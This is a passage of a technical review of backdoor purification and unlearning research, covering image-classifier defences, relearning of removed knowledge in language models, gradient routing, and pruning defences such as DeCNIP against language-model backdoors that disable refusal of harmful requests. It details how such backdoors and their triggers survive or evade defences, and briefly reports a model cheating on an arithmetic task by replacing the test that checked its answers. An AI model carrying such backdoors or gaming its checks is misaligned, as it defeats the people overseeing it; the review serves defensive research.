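Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the test with ten attacks while developing their own defence. The table shows ASR before and after retraining, in percent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. WaNet warps the image slightly, Refool adds a reflection, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack. The last two attacks in the table are designed to evade defences.

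| Attack | ANP | PAM | Exact purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.6 → 3.6 | 0.0 → 58.1 | 0.1 → 0.0 |
| Blend | 4.3 → 27.5 | 0.4 → 20.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| WaNet | 0.6 → 6.9 | 20.3 → 19.4 | 0.3 → 0.1 |
| Refool | 0.7 → 75.0 | 6.7 → 82.5 | 2.6 → 70.8 |
| Input-aware | 4.2 → 51.6 | 8.3 → 9.6 | 1.0 → 0.8 |
| SSBA | 0.7 → 44.9 | 5.8 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 26.1 |
| SIG (stripes) | 12.0 → 71.2 | 4.0 → 69.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
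| Narcissus | 97.5 → 99.3 | 0.0 → 72.7 | 0.5 → 2.6 |
| Adaptive Blend | 17.3 → 62.6 | 54.7 → 72.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Adaptive Patch | 32.9 → 70.9 | 28.4 → 45.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Average | 17.1 → 51.4 | 12.9 → 45.2 | 0.4 → 10.0 |

The results confirm that backdoors often return after ANP, but less completely than in the 2024 study. The largest difference is for BadNets, whose ASR returned to 100% in Min and colleagues' main test but to only 3.6% here. A likely reason is that ANP pruned more heavily this time, reducing clean accuracy on BadNets by 3.8 points, compared with 0.3 points in 2024. Min and colleagues had picked the pruning threshold that best combined a low ASR with high accuracy. That choice favours light pruning, which can lower ASR and still leave a backdoor that is easy to revive.

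The retraining data may also have differed. Zhu and colleagues report adding clean images equal to 0.02% of the training set, which would be ten images, whereas the earlier team used nearly 1,000. The 0.02% figure could be a misprint for 2%.

Backdoors returned much more strongly on Tiny ImageNet. Retraining raised the average ASR after ANP from 34.7% to 82.0%, and the ASR for BadNets from 2.1% to 91.5%. Reconstructive neuron pruning did better there, with its average ASR rising from 21.3% to 37.9%, but on CIFAR-10 its average after retraining, 53.0%, was close to ANP's.

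PAM performed worse than in the original study. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers poorly when the backdoor shares features with the ordinary task. That is plausible for Refool and SIG but doesn't explain BadNets. They also list BadNets among the attacks that PAM resists, which conflicts with the 58.1% in their results.

Exact purification also failed against Refool, with an ASR of 70.8% after retraining. Either the backdoor survived about 20 epochs of training on the real trigger, or two triggered images are enough to teach a network this backdoor from scratch. Retraining a clean network in the same way would show which is true. Zhu and colleagues say clean networks resist the retraining, but their tables contain no results for one.

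Their own defence, BI-BAU, fine-tunes the network on images altered to activate the backdoor without losing their content. The better of its two versions brought the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 3.9% before retraining and 12.5% afterwards, but reduced clean accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%. They used different settings for attacks that are harder to remove, so this result, like PAM's, depends partly on knowing the attack. Both teams also report that attackers can revive some backdoors without retraining the purified network.

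### Looking for the residue directly

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of the backdoor remained in the purified networks, without retraining them. They used the Backdoor Existence Coefficient, which another team had proposed in 2024. It looks at the neurons that react most to the trigger in the backdoored network and compares their activity on triggered images before and after purification. The raw scale runs from 0 for a clean network to 1 for the backdoored one. Zhu and colleagues transform this scale, which changes the two values to about 0.12 and 0.88.

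Networks purified by ANP scored between 0.30 and 0.68, so their neurons still reacted somewhat to the trigger. This suggests that ANP leaves part of the backdoor in place. Regrowth can't explain these scores because the networks had not been retrained.

However, the score is a poor predictor of whether a backdoor will return. For BadNets, ANP scored 0.62 and ASR after retraining was 3.6%. SAU, a defence that fine-tunes on adversarial images, scored 0.17, close to a clean network, but its ASR rose to 96.9%. BTI-DBF scored 0.16 and its ASR rose to 88.6%. Zhu and colleagues present the two measures as complementary evidence for their method, which does well on both, but do not discuss these cases where the measures disagree.

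One possible reason is that the score covers only selected neurons in the last ten convolutional layers. Fine-tuning can change how these neurons respond while other parts of the network still carry the backdoor. ANP leaves the surviving neurons unchanged, so they can still react to the trigger after the neurons that connected them to the target label are pruned. A backdoor may therefore not return quickly even when neurons inside the network still react to the trigger, and may do so even when the neurons in these layers don't react.

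## Knowledge that language models relearn, 2024–2026

Retraining networks pruned with ANP brought attack success rates back to about 82% on average, but it was unclear whether the pruned neurons had regrown or other neurons had taken over from them. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked for such a takeover in language models. They pruned the neurons that responded most to one concept, retrained the models, and tracked which neurons responded to the concept afterwards.

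### Where a pruned concept reappears

Lo and colleagues used DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They describe GPT-2 as having 1.5 billion weights, but their results cover only 12 layers, which fits the smallest version, with about 124 million. They first trained each model for three epochs to find names in news text and label them as people, places, organisations or other. They chose place names as the concept to remove.

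To find the neurons, they ranked every neuron by the absolute difference between its average output on place names and its average output on other words. They then divided the ranking into groups of 100 and gave each group a saliency score, with 1 for the top group. They set the weights of the top-ranked half of the neurons to zero and retrained the models on the same task.

The table shows F1 scores for all types of name. A score of 1 means the model found and labelled every name correctly and made no false detections.

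| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely in two epochs. This is weak evidence that the concept had survived pruning, because the retraining data contained labelled place names and the model had originally needed only three epochs to learn the task. A better test would compare the pruned model with one that had never learned place names. Min and colleagues made this kind of comparison for backdoors, using clean networks.

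The pruning was also imprecise. In DistilBERT it ruined performance on names of every type. In DistilGPT2 it did less harm than random pruning, so the ranking evidently missed many of the neurons most important for the task.

After retraining, the neurons most specific to place names were in different layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of them fell from 22% to 9%, and the fourth layer's share rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, they became more evenly spread across layers. The DistilGPT2 results are unclear, because the share in the unpruned model's last layer is 26% in one table and 7% in another. Saliency is only a ranking, so some neurons always score 1. It shows where the response to place names is strongest, but not how strong it is.

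A second measure, concept similarity, compares what a neuron responded to before pruning and after retraining. Lo and colleagues took the five words that activated the neuron most at each stage, converted them to vectors that represent their meanings, and averaged the vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Here a is the average vector before pruning and b is the average after retraining. A value near 1 means the two sets of words have related meanings.

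In DistilBERT, the neurons that took over place names had usually responded to related words before retraining. One neuron in the fifth layer originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight epochs, "Bronze" was again among its top words, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian", so the neuron responded to both its old concept and the new one.

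Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to take over, but warn that the link is only a tendency. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had a similarity above 0.5 whether or not they had come to represent place names.

If surviving neurons can take over, permanently deleting the pruned ones would not keep a concept from returning.

### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

A relearning test that retrains a model on the removed facts may simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by choosing facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on some of them (the set T), and tested it on the rest (the set V). Retraining on T can't have taught the model the answers in V, so if accuracy on V recovers,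 the model must still have contained them.

They also define what full removal would mean. Suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If Y is the year given in the training data, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, the fact is gone when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Even someone who could inspect every weight would then have to guess the year. High accuracy on V shows that information remains, but low accuracy doesn't prove that it is gone, because a different method might recover it.

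Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion weights. Three datasets tested knowledge from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. For a fourth dataset, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model to learn random birthdays of invented people. In each case they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157.

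They tested three main unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of forget examples and preserves those of retain examples. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger chose settings that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%, and measured

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

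For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. For the birthdays, it was high with RMU but below 35% with the other two. A model can get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so a rate below 35% means the model recovered little or nothing.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easier to reverse. Benchmarks that fine-tune models on invented facts, such as TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

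They also checked whether the test could expose knowledge that was harder to find. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. Unlearning reduced accuracy on those birthdays to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

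Deeb and Roger did not test any pruning methods, but their test could be used to check whether selective pruning removes facts more thoroughly than other methods. The test is not well suited to skills such as coding, because examples of a skill are not independent of one another.

Later unlearning methods have had mixed results. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a method that held up well in a similar test. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of five topics, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. Retraining on 10 of the 20 questions within a single topic recovered only one of the other 10. The question sets are small, but the results show that retraining doesn't always restore most of the removed knowledge.

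*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten content tends to return even when the retraining data is harmless and does not contain it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that this happens because existing methods mainly alter the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and retraining easily reverses those changes. Its method alters minor components instead, and less knowledge returned after retraining.

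Researchers also still use the simpler test of retraining on the forget set. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method does worse under this test, although a full pass through the forget set can also teach the model the facts again. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) controls for this by comparing its results with a model trained only on the retain set. During retraining on a tenth of the forget set, the best version of its method stayed close to that model throughout.

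### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

A model can behave as if it had never learned something and still relearn it quickly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until almost no difference remained.

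When both models were retrained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle. A network that started from random weights and learned to copy the oracle was about as slow as the oracle. The same pattern held for arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the skills to remove. Training a model to match the right outputs therefore doesn't remove the knowledge from its weights, but a new network trained only on those outputs doesn't acquire it.

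Training one network to copy another's outputs is called distillation. Lee and colleagues used it to strengthen ordinary unlearning:

1. Apply an unlearning method to the trained model.
2. Create a new network of the same design with random weights.
3. Train the new network to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities on unlabelled training text.

The new networks relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depends on which unlearning method is used before distillation. For arithmetic, RMU left the model with only 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose. MaxEnt, which makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible, left 80% and 1.3%, and distillation worked better after MaxEnt than after RMU.

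Training a new network from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

where θ contains the weights of the unlearned model and N contains random values like those at the start of training. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the settings in their main comparison, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives noise at 6% of the normal starting strength. The damaged network then learns to copy the undamaged one. A larger α makes relearning slower but the repair longer.

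At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much compute as the retraining, far more than pruning or ordinary unlearning takes, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The method was less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a model the researchers had not trained themselves. They applied it with an α of 0.25 to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP. Relearning slowed, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used text amounting to 0.015% of the original training corpus.

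Pruning was not tried as the first step, although the procedure would allow it. If it were, the new network would copy the pruned model's outputs without inheriting the surviving neurons that can readily take over the role of the pruned ones.

### Deciding in training where knowledge goes

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) reserve part of the network for specific knowledge before training and delete that part afterwards, so they don't have to search for the neurons that hold it.

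Training normally has a forward pass, in which the network makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how each weight affected the error. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass:

1. Run the text through the whole network as usual and calculate the error.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find the gradient of the error for each neuron's output.
3. Multiply each gradient by a mask that depends on the neuron and on the text.
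4. Use the masked gradients to update the weights.

If g(v) is the masked gradient for a unit v, the rule is

g(v) = Σ α(v, u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum covers every unit u that receives v's output, and α(v, u) is the mask on that connection. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training and a mask of 0 blocks the gradient. ANP's masks change what a neuron outputs, but these change only what it learns.

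Suppose a layer has an ordinary neuron A and a reserved neuron B, and the text is about viruses. The gradients are −0.3 for A's output and −0.5 for B's, so raising either output would reduce the error. With a mask of 0 for A and 1 for B, the gradients become 0 and −0.5. Both neurons still contribute to the prediction, but training adjusts B's incoming weights and not A's. Over many such texts, B learns to predict them.

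Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. They added neurons to some layers and routed certain words from these stories to the new neurons. After training, they deleted those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories.

They then retrained the model on 64 forget stories. When every forget story was labelled, gradient routing was only about as robust as RMU after a correction for its general loss of performance, and less robust than filtering the data. When some of the stories were unlabelled, filtering left them in the training data, and gradient routing removed more than filtering did. Gradient routing also worsened performance on the retain set, and did so more as more data was routed.

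In a model with 700 million weights, 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", were routed to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons harmed the model's performance more on ordinary web text than on virology text. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two virology examples, the loss on virology text was 0.182 higher than before deletion, and the loss on web text was 0.032 higher. These are increases in perplexity of about 20% and 3%. The removal was selective, but much of the initial effect had disappeared.

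The increase was almost as large when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed words out of the measurement. They call this absorption. Once the reserved neurons can predict some virology text, they also help to predict related, unlabelled text. This reduces the remaining error, so other neurons are less likely to learn the same thing.

### Stricter masks and slower relearning

Masking the gradient of a neuron's output protects its incoming weights, but the weights that carry its output onwards can still change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, closed this gap by masking the gradients of the weights themselves. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of training text differently:

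| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | Normal | Gradients of all ordinary weights set to 0 | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | All |
| Labelled as retain data | Reserved weights set to 0 | Normal | Ordinary weights only |

The last row prepares the model for deletion, because it has to predict this text without the reserved weights.

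Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the knowledge to remove. In each block of layers, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for it. After deleting these parts, they retrained the model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology text used |
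|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

The method kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the stricter filter did, but training took about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge.

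To measure how much of the data meant to be forgotten leaked into the ordinary weights, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 Spanish tokens, although it had processed 144 million unlabelled ones, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but these are very small models, and none of the experiments tested a dangerous capability.

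Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models with up to five billion weights and to several kinds of knowledge at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module for each subject to every MLP layer:

output = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(input)

E₁ is the main MLP, which is always on, and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 or 0, so a developer can switch a subject on for some users and off for others. Training on text about a subject always updates that subject's module. It also updates the rest of the network some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so the separation is less strict than in selective gradient masking.

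The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With complete labels, GRAM came close to separately filtered models on both retained and removed subjects. It also resisted retraining on 512 passages about as well as the filtered models did, whereas the same retraining reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

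When only half the data was labelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. The 0.60 is high partly because much of the ability to predict a virology article, for example, comes from general knowledge of English.

One GRAM run took as much compute as training one ordinary model, while filtering needed five runs for the five combinations of subjects. The modules added at most 10% to the active weights in the MLP layers. When the labels were complete, a simpler approach did equally well, which was to train a model without the four subjects, freeze it, and train a small add-on for each. GRAM worked better when labels were missing and when several modules were switched on together. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

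### Imposing a location or searching for one

Cloud and colleagues suggest that pruned concepts may return quickly because the relevant neurons are hard to find after training. The experiments of Lo and colleagues suggest that even if a search finds every neuron that responds to a concept, the neurons for related concepts remain and can take over. Gradient routing limits what those neurons learn from the forget data during training, which may be why relearning took about as long as it did after filtering.

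However, a developer has to choose the knowledge before training and label at least some of the text that contains it. Someone who downloads a finished model can't do either, and an attacker has no reason to confine a backdoor to neurons that are easy to delete.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, come closest to using the method on a finished model. They freeze the model's weights, add two sets of new neurons, and route unwanted behaviour that arises in further training to one set. In one experiment, a model learned to cheat on an arithmetic task by replacing the test that checked its answers, and deleting that set almost eliminated the cheating. This works only for behaviour that the model learns after the neurons are added, so it can't remove a backdoor already in the frozen weights.

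## Pruning backdoors out of generative language models, 2025–2026

To remove a backdoor already in a language model's weights, a defender has to search for it. A backdoor in a text classifier produces a wrong label, as in an image classifier, but models that write open-ended answers have needed different methods.

### Six ways to prune attention heads

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways of choosing which attention heads to prune from a BERT model trained to label short texts as positive or negative. They tested two backdoors that made the model label negative sentences as positive. One responded to a sentence structure in which a subordinate clause and a comma come before the main clause. The other responded to text rewritten in the style of the Bible or poetry. Neither used a trigger word. The defender didn't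 know the trigger and had no trustworthy version of the model, but did have 60,570 clean training sentences.

The six strategies differ in which heads they remove:

- Gradient pruning removes the heads whose weights have the least effect on the error on clean sentences. It measures the effect by the size of the gradient for one of each head's weight matrices.
- Gradient pruning with sparsification does the same but also penalises large weights during fine-tuning.
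- Layer-wise pruning removes the heads with the lowest variance, taking 20% of the heads in early layers and up to 80% in deep ones.
- Randomised pruning removes heads at random to make several pruned models, which it uses together.
- Reinforcement-learning pruning usually removes the head with the lowest variance and sometimes a random one.
- Bayesian pruning removes the heads with the lowest uncertainty, which it estimates by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off.

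All six strategies monitor accuracy on clean validation sentences to avoid pruning too much. In gradient pruning, for example, the defender stops when accuracy falls below 85% and then fine-tunes the model. The published rule for the reinforcement-learning strategy uses variance scores calculated in advance, so the strategy doesn't appear to learn from the results of earlier pruning.

The table shows clean accuracy and then the label flip rate, which is the share of triggered negative sentences that BERT labels as positive. Both are percentages.

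| Method | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 91.9 / 41.7 | 92.3 / 35.4 |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 91.5 / 33.4 | 91.3 / 28.2 |
| Gradient | 91.6 / 31.7 | 91.3 / 30.3 |
| Gradient with sparsification | 92.7 / 33.6 | 91.0 / 31.6 |
| Layer-wise | 92.6 / 37.4 | 92.5 / 33.0 |
| Randomised | 92.4 / 37.5 | 92.6 / 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7 / 35.5 | 92.8 / 28.1 |
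| Bayesian | 92.6 / 37.4 | 92.6 / 29.5 |

Chapagain and colleagues conclude that gradient pruning works best against the structural trigger and reinforcement learning against the stylistic one. But these strategies were only 1.6 and 0.1 percentage points better, respectively, than fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, and the fine-tuning results had a standard deviation of almost 4 points, so pruning contributed very little.

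One reason may be that none of the six criteria tests for signs of a backdoor. Most remove whatever seems least useful on clean sentences, as Fine-Pruning did with neurons. How much of the backdoor remained is also unclear, because the results include no BERT model without a backdoor for comparison. Rewriting a review in biblical style may make it harder to classify, so a clean model would probably misclassify some of the rewritten reviews too.

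### From a wrong label to open text

A trigger made of words is harder to reconstruct than a patch of pixels. Wang and colleagues could make each pixel of a candidate trigger slightly more or less opaque and follow the gradient. A token is either in the prompt or not, so researchers can only use gradients to choose which replacements to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers.

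A generative model also has no target label. There are countless ways to word an answer to a dangerous question, so a defender can't search class by class. ANP may not work either, because it relies on backdoors causing errors on clean data when activated, and activating a backdoor that makes the model answer such questions might have little effect on its predictions of ordinary text.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, add that the backdoor must affect a whole sequence of words, each of which depends on the ones before it. They name ANP among the methods that are difficult to transfer, but did not test it. They did test Chapagain and colleagues' gradient pruning on five generative models with backdoors that switch off refusal. It cut the average attack success rate from 65.2% to 31.1%, but did serious damage. The share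 of HumanEval programming problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved fell from 49.0% to 12.4%.

This supports the claim that methods for classifiers transfer badly to generative models, though the comparison put gradient pruning at a disadvantage. Chapagain and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT on tens of thousands of sentences, whereas the data for the generative models came from JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful requests.

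### Searching for strings that act like the trigger

Li and colleagues developed DeCNIP, which reconstructs a substitute for the trigger and uses it to find the neurons to weaken. They first tested how exact a trigger has to be by planting backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and putting all or part of the trigger before 50 harmful requests. In one Llama model, the full trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of requests and "OpenAI" alone on 64%. In another, "BadMagic" worked on 70% and "BadM" on 32%. Fragments could be much weaker in Qwen, where "BadMagic" worked on 50% of requests and "gic" on 6%.

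They conclude that many strings can activate the same backdoor and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. The claim about position is too strong, because moving "Discussing OpenAI" from the start of the prompt to the end reduced its success rate in Llama from 66% to 18%. The claim about strings is plausible, but they don't give the success rate without any trigger, and without it we can't rule out that some of these models became more willing to answer harmful requests in general. In a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B that Hughes and colleagues examined, non-trigger tokens had a median success rate of 53%.

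They also compared the activity inside the backdoored models for three kinds of prompt: harmless, harmful, and harmful with the trigger. In the middle layers, adding the trigger made the activity for harmful prompts more like that for harmless ones. DeCNIP therefore searches for a short string m that makes the model respond to harmful requests as if they were harmless. It minimises

Σ cross-entropy(M(m + x), M(y))

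where x is a harmful request, y is a harmless one, and M gives the model's output probabilities. Cross-entropy is small when the two sets of probabilities are similar.

The search starts with three neutral tokens. In each round, it uses gradients to list promising replacements, tries a batch of single-token replacements, and keeps the best. It then checks how often the resulting string makes the model comply with the harmful requests, and saves the string if the rate exceeds a threshold.

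In the experiments, that threshold was 90% of the original trigger's success rate. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate this number, although Li and colleagues say their defender doesn't need the trigger. A fixed threshold might work, but they don't report testing one.

Most of the strings the search found were meaningless and unrelated to the planted triggers. On 712 new harmful requests, they worked about as well as the originals. Their average ASR was 80.3% on Llama-2, compared with 82.4% for the originals, and 32.2% on Gemma-2, compared with 30.0%.

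### Triggers or jailbreaks?

A string that makes a model comply with harmful requests may be a jailbreak, which exploits a weakness the model would have had even without a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tested three search methods that use gradients in a similar way to DeCNIP. None recovered a planted trigger, and the searches converged on strings that work as general jailbreaks.

A simpler search did better. It tested about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, and ranked them by success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This works only when the trigger is in the list, so it suits single words and not longer phrases. It also fails when most tokens succeed, as in one Qwen model trained to label dangerous messages as safe, where 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger.

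Hughes and colleagues found a measure that usually separates the two kinds of string. They look at the signal for refusal inside the model and calculate σ, which measures how strongly changes in the prompt alter that signal's dependence on the weights. For a string c they compute

ρ = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so it tends to lower σ. Discarding every string with a ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers.

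Li and colleagues did not check DeCNIP's strings this way or test them on models without a backdoor, so it is unclear whether DeCNIP finds the backdoor or a weakness in the model's refusal. This may matter less for repairing the model, provided the string and the real trigger activate the same neurons.

### Isolating and weakening the neurons

DeCNIP next measures the average activity of each MLP neuron on 100 harmless requests, on 50 harmful ones, and on the harmful ones with the strings it found. It averages the first two to get a normal value, A, and calls the third T. It selects a neuron as critical to the backdoor if both values are positive and

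T − A > η and (T − A) / A > λ

The thresholds differ between models, with η from 1 to 1.5 and λ either 0.25 or 0.5. If η is 1 and λ is 0.25, a neuron that rises from 2 to 3.5 qualifies, an increase of 1.5, or 75%, but one that rises from 10 to 11.5 doesn't, because 1.5 is only 15% of its normal value. In two of the three weight matrices of each MLP layer, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose average changes sign and moves by more than η.

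DeCNIP could select the wrong neurons because it uses a neuron's average value across harmless and harmful requests as its normal value. For example, a neuron might average 4 on harmless requests and 0 on harmful ones, giving it a normal value of 2. If the trigger makes a harmful request look harmless, as Li and colleagues observed, the neuron's value rises to 4. DeCNIP then selects the neuron because 4 is twice its normal value, even though 4 is typical for it on harmless requests.

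The rule also misses neurons that support refusal if a trigger works by reducing their activity, for example from 3 to 0.5. Weakening these neurons would not help anyway, because the defence would need to make them more active.

Finally, DeCNIP multiplies the weights of the selected neurons by a damping factor α. The default is 0.1, although the paper's list of settings gives 0.01. If DeCNIP selects the same neuron in both matrices that feed an MLP layer's output, the two reductions multiply, and the neuron's contribution falls to less than a hundredth of its original value.

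The choice of α shows that this is not strictly pruning. The table gives results for the backdoor with the trigger "Discussing OpenAI". Each cell shows ASR, then the share of HumanEval problems solved, both in percent.

| α | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neurons pruned) | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 4.2 / 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 / 4.5 | 2.4 / 1.3 | 4.7 / 12.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 / 47.9 | 4.7 / 79.3 | 4.8 / 57.4 |
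| 0.25 | 1.8 / 48.5 | 41.7 / 79.5 | 8.6 / 59.1 |
| 0.5 | 15.3 / 48.8 | 68.5 / 80.2 | 15.0 / 59.2 |
| 1 (no change) | 86.5 / 48.9 | 78.5 / 81.0 | 26.5 / 60.4 |

Fully pruning about 0.1% of the neurons almost completely destroyed the models' ability to write working code, so ordinary tasks also depend on the selected neurons. DeCNIP works because greatly weakening these neurons disables the backdoor but leaves the models able to do those tasks. The margin is narrow for Qwen3, where raising α from 0.1 to 0.25 restored more than half of the original ASR.

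### How well DeCNIP worked

Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on four backdoors in each of five models with seven to nine billion weights. All four made the model comply with harmful requests. Two came from training on poisoned examples and two from editing the weights directly. An attack counted as a success if one classifier judged the answer unsafe and another confirmed that it followed the harmful instruction.

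The table shows the average ASR with the original triggers, in percent. The fine-tuning defence trains the model on examples of safe answers.

| Model | No defence | Gradient pruning of heads | Fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4 | 28.0 | 54.1 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 50.1 | 52.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0 | 13.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 31.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
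| Qwen3-8B | 64.6 | 33.0 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 65.2 | 31.1 | 22.6 | 2.5 |

The other five defences left an average ASR of 30% to 52%. They include a generic pruning method for shrinking models, one that prunes attention heads, and storing the weights at lower precision. On Qwen2.5, fine-tuning left a slightly lower ASR than DeCNIP did, but it also reduced the share of HumanEval problems the model solved from 74.8% to 0.4%.

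The averages in the table amount to a 96% reduction, consistent with the claim of more than 95%. DeCNIP was less effective on Llama-2-7B, where two of the four backdoors still worked on about 16% of requests. On Llama-2-70B, the sixth and largest model, average ASR fell by 87%, from 56.5% to 7.3%.

The claim that models kept 97% of their abilities is also based on an average over three tests. Scores for everyday instructions hardly changed, and HumanEval scores fell by 2% to 6% of their original values. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, Llama-3.1's score fell by 8%.

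ASR fell sharply with little loss of ability, but the experiments don't establish that the choice of neurons was responsible, because they didn't include a comparison with damping the same number of random neurons. In the work on memorised phone numbers, damping random neurons had about half the effect of damping the chosen ones. The results also don't show how often the repaired models refuse harmful requests without a trigger, or whether they refuse more harmless requests than before. The everyday-instruction scores make a large increase in refusals of harmless requests unlikely.

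Li and colleagues did not test DeCNIP against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it. They tested a useful variety of attacks, but none targets DeCNIP's search or its rule for choosing neurons.

### What generic pruning says about the premise

DeCNIP assumes that a backdoor depends on a small set of neurons. Pruning experiments by Hughes and colleagues support this assumption for backdoors that switch off refusal, but not for those that produce a hostile tone. The attack success rate of the hostile-tone backdoors even rose after pruning removed 90% of the attention heads or MLP layers.

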